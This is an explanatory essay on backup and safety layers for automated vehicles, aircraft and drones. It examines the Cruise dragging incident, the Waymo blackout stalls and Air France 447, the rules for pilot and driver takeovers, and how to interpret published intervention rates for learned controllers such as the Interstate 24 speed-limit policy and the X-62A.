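Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. Koopman is more critical, because Exponent's own calculation shows that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it. The dragging is a separate issue because it began after the car had stopped.

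After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the type of object, the point of impact and the estimated severity. A frontal impact with a person should have triggered an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked objects for this purpose had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The software calculated that she was beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

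The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on. If the car had identified the point of impact correctly, or if the map had been correct, it would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a check for broken parts wouldn't have helped.

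Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before it moved, even if that meant blocking the road. He suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which cars were stranded may have encouraged Cruise to design the car to pull over. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have realized the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

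Three weeks later, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless service on the grounds that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and that the footage the department first saw had ended at the initial stop. Cruise's lawyers later concluded that the company had tried to show the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered.

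In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove 5 million miles, roughly Cruise's total at the time, would have a 5–39% chance of at least one such collision. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would average one to ten a year.

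The recall fixed the response to this kind of collision, but the updated software was never tested for long in driverless service. Cruise had gone out of business by January 2025, when NHTSA closed the federal investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### Waymo cars in a power cut

Waiting for a human also has risks, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

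Waymo at first declined to say how many of its vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It later told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At a hearing in March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). That is about two per vehicle, although some may have been ordinary gridlock. Fire trucks and buses got stuck behind the cars.

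A Waymo manager testified that the cars coped early in the blackout and that the trouble grew in the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A queue behaves this way. In a hypothetical example, 20 remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost none | Seconds |
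| 35 | A few | Seconds |
| 50 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The queue keeps growing as long as requests exceed the staff's capacity. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear it. Stalled cars add to the problem by blocking other cars. Stanford CIS, a law school center, points out that staff may have to free particular robotaxis first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

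Most estimates of how often a fallback will occur also implicitly assume that fallbacks are independent of each other. If each of 829 cars needed help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, about eight would need it at any moment, and there would rarely be more than 20. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason. Testing cars one by one can't reveal this problem, because each car's request is reasonable.

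During the blackout, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive after hearing that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders. The confirmation requests dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

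Reducing the number of requests shortens queues but gives people fewer chances to catch a car's mistake at a dark intersection. Waymo has not published figures showing how large this loss is. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

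### Mass stoppages in 2026

In the largest later case, which had a different cause, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway.

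GDN Online reported that the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. In San Francisco, something outside the cars affected all of them, and their shared weakness was the remote staff. The Wuhan fault seems to have been in Baidu's own system, so more remote workers might not have helped.

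Some Waymo cars also ran out of charge in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Running out of charge is a particularly bad way to stop because the car can't drive to a better place first. In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo again paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

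The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such incidents to the company's expansion to 15 US cities, where its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. Staff at California's utilities commission have also asked Waymo to explain its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to a letter from the commission (CPUC, 2026).

### A human as the backup

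Many systems hand control to a person when the automation reaches its limits. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. According to the final report by the French investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers turned off their stall protection, the same function that had activated wrongly on Qantas flight 72 eight months earlier.

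Disconnecting was reasonable because the autopilot needs a valid airspeed. The aircraft was in steady, level flight, so the crew could have kept it flying by holding roughly the same pitch and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

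Valid airspeed readings had returned within about a minute. The pilots' job was harder because they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. It was also harder because the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and silenced the stall warning when the measured speed fell very low. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could then restart the warning.

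Drivers get less training than airline pilots and often have much less time to take control. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, mostly in simulators, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took over at their own pace. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, and the slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds.

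A driver who needs T seconds to respond must receive the request at a distance of at least

d = vT + v²/(2a)

from a stationary obstacle. The table gives this distance at v = 30 m/s (67 mph) with braking at a = 8 m/s².

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 81 m | 137 m |
| 6.1 s | 183 m | 239 m |
| 25.7 s | 771 m | 827 m |

Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety case, since about half of all drivers may need longer. Takeover time also measures only the first response. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after they took over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself, which makes the automatic stop a second backup after the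 driver.

A person, like a machine, is a valid backup only if the situation is still recoverable when they take control. The accidents in this section and the previous one show what else a person needs.

| Requirement | Where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Attention | Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at a phone |
| Time | Cruise's remote staff connected after the pull-over had begun |
| Knowledge of the system | Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual |
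| Enough control | The second 737 MAX crew could not move the tail by hand |
| Practice | The crew of flight 447 had not trained for their situation |
| A manageable workload | Waymo's staff received more requests than they could answer |

Attention is the hardest of these requirements to sustain. Even short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle reduce vigilance and slow responses, according to Visual Expert, a website on human factors. A professional such as the safety pilot of the X-62A, a research jet that learned policies have flown, comes much closer to meeting the requirements than a commuter. Better automation makes the problem worse in one respect, because a person who takes over only once a year gets almost no practice.

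### Landing, hovering and returning home

Small drones usually have three simple backup actions, and each relies on something that may have just failed.

| Action | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | Clear ground below and a correct height reading | Over water, a road or a crowd |
| Hover | A position measurement and enough charge | After losing satellite positioning, in strong wind, or with a nearly empty battery |
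| Return home | A correct home position, a clear route and enough charge | Under a bridge or trees, near tall buildings, or against the wind |

Hovering is a drone's closest equivalent to stopping, but it uses power continuously and depends on position measurements. A drone that can keep itself level but can't measure its position drifts with the wind, and in a wind of 8 m/s it may travel 80 metres in ten seconds.

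A drone returning home often climbs to a preset height, then flies straight to the take-off point. Suppose it flies at 15 m/s through the air and has travelled 3 kilometres with a 10 m/s wind behind it. The outward flight took two minutes, but the return takes ten because the drone covers only 5 m/s over the ground against the wind. If a full battery lasts 30 minutes and the backup starts at 25% charge, the drone has 7.5 minutes of flight left and comes down 750 metres short of home. A fixed battery threshold is therefore unsafe unless it allows for distance and wind.

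A backup landing ends by switching off the motors, which can make the drone fall if the software wrongly concludes that it has already landed. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell from the air at a test range in Oregon. They weren't performing a backup manoeuvre, but Bloomberg reported in 2025 that faulty lidar readings in the rain had led the software to treat them as already on the ground and cut the power.

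### Choosing and checking the backup's action

A machine with several backups, like the robot of Jäger and colleagues, can choose one that suits the situation. A drone over a lake could return home, while one with a weak battery over an empty field could land. But the choice depends on a correct diagnosis. Cruise's car had a suitable emergency stop but pulled over instead because its diagnosis was wrong.

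Designers can allow for this by comparing the harm from each mistake. Suppose dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Staying put is then better whenever the chance that somebody is under the car is above 1 in 100,000. After any impact with an object that might be a person, the chance is far higher than that, so the car doesn't need to identify the person or the point of impact to make the right choice. On a railway crossing, moving could be better, because staying put might kill the passengers.

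If a person has to take over, the automation should first bring the machine into a state that requires no quick decision. A car can slow down and increase its distance from the vehicle ahead while it alerts the driver. A drone with good position data can hover while its operator studies the camera image. An airplane can't stop in flight, but software could hold the last steady pitch and power for a short time after the airspeed readings fail, if the other sensors still agree. This would give the crew time to work out what has happened, though engineers would have to make sure it didn't hide the fault.

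A fleet needs to limit simultaneous requests to the number its staff can handle. Operators can test this limit by simulating a power cut or network failure that affects every car at once. When the queue gets too long, cars that haven't yet reached an intersection where the traffic lights are out could park somewhere harmless instead of joining the queue. They need to do this while parking places are still available and reachable.

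The backup's path needs the same checks as the policy's. The monitor in Black-Box Simplex does this by simulating every stored list of commands, including the final stop. But a simulation is only as accurate as its model of the surroundings, and Cruise's software did not identify that a person was under the car. Koopman's rule is that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every nearby person is, including anyone who may be underneath.

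Checks have to continue while the backup acts. The fault that ended the dragging came from wheel-speed sensors, which could not detect a trapped person. The first wheel slip occurred 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car didn't stop until five seconds after that slip. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it from its top speed of 7.7 mph in half a second. A simple rule to stop immediately if any wheel slips just after a collision would have shortened the dragging, even with the wrong diagnosis and the wrong map.

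## How often backups acted in the field

Accident investigations show what a safety layer did during an accident, but not how often it acts in normal operation. Few operators of learned policies publish that frequency, and the published figures are easy to misread.

### What an intervention rate has to state

A rate of backup use means little without its unit (trips, time or decisions) and the total it was measured over. For example, if a delivery robot makes 100 ten-minute trips and its backup takes over once on 20 of them, for three seconds each time, the backup acted on 20% of trips, for 0.1% of the driving time, or once every 50 minutes on average.

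The conditions matter as much. If the robot made 25 of its 100 trips through a lunchtime crowd and all 20 takeovers happened on those, the backup acted on 20% of trips overall, but on 80% of the crowded trips and none of the others.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as an intervention. Some systems restrict the policy before any monitor checks it. Masking removes forbidden options before the policy chooses, and clipping changes an out-of-range command to the nearest permitted value. Either can change the machine's behavior as much as a takeover does, but intervention counts may omit both.

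### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The largest published record comes from 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carry about 160,000 vehicles a day. A learned policy began setting the variable speed limits there on 8 March 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the policy's first seven weeks of daily operation with ordinary drivers.

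The signs hang on 67 gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, the policy picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each gantry. Its inputs are traffic speed and density at that gantry and the next one upstream, and the limit it has just picked for the next gantry downstream. The researchers trained it in a simulation with eight gantries, then ran it on live sensor data without posting its limits before connecting it to the signs.

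One mask and three guards make the limits comply with the highway authority's rules.

| Layer | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | A limit may be at most 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream | The next gantry is at 40, so the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 |
| Speed matching | A choice of 30, or of 70 on a crowded road, has to fit the actual speed of traffic | The policy chooses 30 but traffic moves at 43 mph, so the sign shows 50 |
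| Maximum limit | No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road | The policy chooses 70 where the maximum is 55, so the sign shows 55 |
| Debounce | A single gantry may not show a higher limit than both its neighbors | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50 |

Most of these rules keep the limits consistent and easy to explain to drivers, so an override doesn't mean a guard prevented a crash. Speed matching may even reduce performance somewhat, because it rules out unusual ways of using speed limits to break up traffic waves.

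According to the abstract, the policy was in control up to 98% of the time. That figure is the highest of eight, all calculated from the same 8,923,106 decisions between 8 March and 24 April 2024. The table gives the share of decisions that no guard changed.

| Direction and hours | All gantries | Without the ten that have special limits |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.3% | 93.1% |
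| Eastbound, whole day | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.3% | 86.6% |

Ten gantries, six of them westbound, have a maximum speed limit below 70 mph. Every gantry uses the same network, which doesn't account for these lower maximums, so it outputs 70 mph in free-flowing traffic and the maximum-limit guard lowers it. The six make up 17.6% of the westbound gantries, and the guard made 16.1% of all westbound decisions, so it set the limit at those six about 91% of the time.

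Leaving these gantries out is defensible, because the correction reflects a known gap in the design and not a misjudgement of the traffic. But it excludes most of the decisions the guards changed. By a rough calculation from the published shares, the guards changed about 1.4 million decisions, only about 160,000 of them at the 57 ordinary gantries.

The guards also acted more often in peak hours than the daily averages show. At the ordinary gantries, they changed 1.6% of westbound decisions over the whole day but 6.9% in the morning peak. Eastbound, they changed 2.5% over the whole day but 13.4% in the afternoon peak. The daily averages are lower because traffic flows freely for most of the night, when choosing 70 is easy.

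Zhang and colleagues compared the overrides with a map of traffic speeds on one April morning. The policy usually recognized steady free flow and steady congestion, and it lowered the speed limits in smooth steps ahead of a new jam. The guards were still needed where one wave of congestion followed another or traffic sped up again. Speed matching accounted for most of the overrides, contributing 11.8 of the 13.4 percentage points in the eastbound peak.

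These figures don't count the changes made by the mask. If the next gantry is at 40 and the network's first choice would have been 70, the sign may show 50, and the decision still counts as the policy's own. The network's first choice therefore reached the signs less often than the table indicates, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the mask changed it. The traffic center's software also checks every limit again before posting it, and the paper doesn't report how many it rejected.

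The data set behind the published rate is also missing about 4% of the expected decisions. With 67 gantries and a decision every 30 seconds, 48 full days would produce about 9.26 million decisions. Outages or a late start on the first day may explain the gap. The published rate does not cover whatever controlled the signs at those times.

### One hundred cars on the same road

Sixteen months earlier, in November 2022, researchers had tested a different learned policy on the same freeway. They ran it in 100 Nissan Rogues to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves in the morning traffic (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). The field test was supervised, with recruited drivers at the wheel.

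The policy chose two settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds), and never worked the pedals itself. The deployed network didn't receive the distance to the car in front, so the cruise control and the driver were responsible for keeping that distance.

Software clipped the speed setting in two steps, first to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, then to between 20 and 73 mph.

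| Car's average speed | Speed settings the policy could choose |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | 20 mph only |
| 30 mph | 20 to 35 mph |
| 50 mph | 35 to 55 mph |
| 70 mph | 55 to 73 mph |

When the vehicle was traveling at 15 mph or less, the two clips together always set the speed command to 20 mph, whatever the network chose. In the slowest part of a traffic wave, the network could therefore control only the gap to the vehicle ahead.

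Other switches depended on location and communication rather than danger. The policy ran only on the westbound side, away from side streets, and when a central server permitted it. Otherwise the cars used the ordinary cruise control.

Many of the problems that week came from this surrounding software. On Monday, more than 80 cars used the ordinary cruise control and five tried the policy. The test for westbound travel was unreliable, and the speed setting defaulted to 59 mph at a full stop. On Tuesday, bad weather kept most cars off the road. On Wednesday, more than 80 cars ran the policy, but the server that supplied target speeds was down for about ten minutes, and some places on the eastbound side registered as westbound. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. On Friday, all 100 cars ran the policy, and the log lists no problems.

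The same paper describes a failsafe that brakes at 3 m/s² when a collision is less than six seconds away by a cautious estimate. The failsafe was part of an earlier controller that commanded acceleration directly. The researchers did not use that controller in the 100-car test.

Jang and colleagues don't publish an intervention rate, and any rate would depend on how interventions were defined. In dense traffic, cruise control slows for the car ahead much of the time. Counting every such moment would give a high rate all morning, although this is how cruise control normally works. Counting only the clips would give a rate near 100% below 15 mph. The closest equivalent to a takeover would be a driver braking or switching the system off, but Jang and colleagues don't report how often that happened either.

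### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to fly experimental control software. Its safety layer works like a Simplex switch whose final backup is a human pilot. According to The Air Current, the layer monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and transfers control to a safety pilot. The pilots can also disengage the software.

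The trip system was proven in the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when it installed learned agents in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things still seem to be going badly at first and then slowly improve. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, explain that the aircraft limits experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room for such a recovery.

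Learned agents flew the aircraft on 12 supervised test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Lockheed Martin (2023) reports that they flew for more than 17 hours that month. In September 2023, also under supervision, an agent fought mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph.

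Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in total and reports that the pilots didn't have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, and reports that the program manager said pilots never had to take control from the agents in that period. Neither account mentions a pilot takeover.

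Neither gives a count of automatic trips. If a trip disengages the agent in time, the pilot has no reason to touch the switch, so an unused switch could mean there were no trips or dozens. An official on one of the two programs credited the trip system with letting engineers fly updated agents within hours of a previous flight, but this doesn't show how often the system acted.

Accounts of later flights also omit how often backups acted. In April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet on eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that a parallel program tested new rules to keep agents within limits set by the user. Defence Industry Europe describes missile-evasion flights with more than 100 test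 points, and The Aviationist (2026) notes that test pilots were aboard to disengage the agent. In July, DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced that an agent was flying a modified standard F-16 in Florida. The jet has a switch that lets the pilot choose between human and AI control.

| Deployment | Published exposure | Published interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | 8,923,106 decisions | 1.6% to 21.7% of decisions, depending on gantries and hours |
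| 100 cars on Interstate 24 | Three mornings with 80 to 100 cars running the policy | None |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | 21 flights | No pilot takeovers. No count of automatic trips |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | 27 intercepts on eight flights | None |
| X-62A missile evasion | More than 100 test points | None |
| Modified F-16s, 2026 | None | None |

"None" means that the accounts give no number, not that the number was zero. The Auto GCAS accounts report saves but give no count of failures. SOTER's 109 takeovers in 104 hours give a rate, but the hours were simulated.

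### What a clean record proves

Suppose each flight has the same chance p of a pilot takeover, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 21 flights this gives 13%. The record therefore can't rule out a policy that needs a pilot on one flight in eight.

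| Flights without a takeover | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation 3/n is good for more than about 20 flights, and it also works for hours. If the 17 hours in December 2022 passed without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one every 5.7 hours.

Even 13% is optimistic, because it assumes that all 21 flights tested the same thing. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. If the final version had flown only five of them, its rate of pilot takeovers could be as high as 45%, even with no takeovers in those five. The testers also flew gentler manoeuvres before harder ones, so the early flights are weak evidence about the later ones. The calculation covers only takeovers by pilots and can't be applied to the automatic trips, because nobody has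 published that there were none.

Twenty-one flights are too few to distinguish a policy that never needs a takeover from one that needs help fairly often. The results don't suggest that the agents flew badly.

### Two explanations for a low rate

A larger sample doesn't settle everything, because a low intervention rate has two possible causes. The policy may rarely get into danger, or the monitor may rarely notice when it does. Compare two invented systems over 100,000 decisions:

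| | Dangerous commands | Caught by the monitor | Missed | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy, sensitive monitor | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Poor policy, insensitive monitor | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.1% |

The rate is the same, and no amount of further counting would reveal the difference.

On Interstate 24, the speed-matching guard checks the speed limit chosen by the policy only when that limit is 30 mph, or when it is 70 mph on a crowded road. If traffic is moving at 20 mph and the next gantry downstream shows 50, a limit of 60 passes this guard and can count as a decision that needed no correction.

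The high share of unchanged decisions shows only that the guards seldom found a violation. Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence that the policy is robust. They had found that traffic on the real road differed more from their simulation than it did from one day to the next. Data on crashes and travel times, which they expected to analyze later, would be needed to judge whether the guards' limits were good.

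To tell the two explanations apart, engineers need a record of danger that doesn't come from the monitor. They can get one by running the monitor without letting it take control, while a pilot watches for danger. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe an earlier test, Have Raider, on the aircraft that became the X-62A. Its airborne collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have taken over, and a safety pilot was responsible for preventing collisions. Engineers can compare such a log with the pilot's interventions. An entry when the pilot saw no danger suggests a false intervention, and a pilot takeover without an entry suggests a missed one.

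### Provoking the backup

A backup that seldom acts gets little testing from normal use. Fault injection can test it by deliberately creating a fault or a dangerous command and checking the response. Some laboratory tests did this on a small scale. In one, researchers doubled the speed commands of the rover in the corridor.

The closest equivalent on a full-size aircraft took place on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, had a human pilot play the part of a bad policy and try to break the limits of a safety filter. The tests covered 14 scenarios on five flights. Like the racing-drone filter, this one blends the pilot's command with a backup's, in this case a level 180-degree turn. If h is the smallest margin during the simulated turn, the backup's share is

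λ = e^(−βh)

while h is positive, and 100% once h reaches zero. The constant β sets how quickly the backup's share grows.

With this formula, the intervention rate also depends on the threshold chosen for counting an intervention, because λ, the backup's share, is never exactly zero. If β is 0.005 per foot, λ is 0.7% with 1,000 feet of margin, 22% with 300 feet and 61% with 100 feet. Counting every moment with λ above zero gives a rate of 100%, while counting only moments with λ above 50% gives a far lower rate for the same flight.

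In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between these limits, and the pilot always kept partial control. In other tests, the pilot banked hard toward a forbidden area while the filter held the aircraft parallel to the area's edge. The filter returned control when the pilot turned away, and intervened again when the pilot steered toward the boundary from the other side.

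The tests also revealed weaknesses that would not have appeared in quiet flights. The aircraft bounced gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the filter's and the pilot's inputs alternately dominated. The filter also began to act farther from the floor than necessary. In the tests with a limit of 4 g, the filter never commanded more than that, but the aircraft briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g because its real response was more complicated than the model. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, although some failed on a strict reading of the g limit.

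By the same calculation as before, 14 successes out of 14 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 81%. Showing with 95% confidence that a backup works at least 95% of the time takes 59 tests without a failure, and showing that it works at least 99% of the time takes 299. If real danger arose once in 1,000 hours, waiting for 59 cases would take about 59,000 hours, but a test team can create that many in weeks.

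Testers can check collision avoidance without putting a second aircraft at risk. For a proposed formation-flying test, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues plan to begin with a simulated lead aircraft that sends its position to the real wingman. They could then test the wingman's collision avoidance at a closing speed that would be too dangerous with two crewed aircraft.

Fault injection covers only the faults somebody thought of. The X-62A tests included bad commands from the pilot, but not false sensor readings, a frozen computer or weak controls. Reviewers of the A330's flight computers had simulated many failures, but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A useful set of injected faults therefore has to test each assumption behind the backup, and engineers should add every unexpected fault from real operation.

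Injection takes very little effort for software such as the speed-limit guards, and the debounce rule would be a good place to start. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, 40, the limit of 60 is higher than both its neighbors. If the guard lowers it to 30, the sequence becomes 30, 30, 50, 40, and the 50 is now higher than both its neighbors. The guard has already checked that gantry, because it works upstream from the far end of the road. The deployed software may well handle this case, for instance by repeating the check. An engineer could find out by entering those four numbers into the project's separate test copy of the system.
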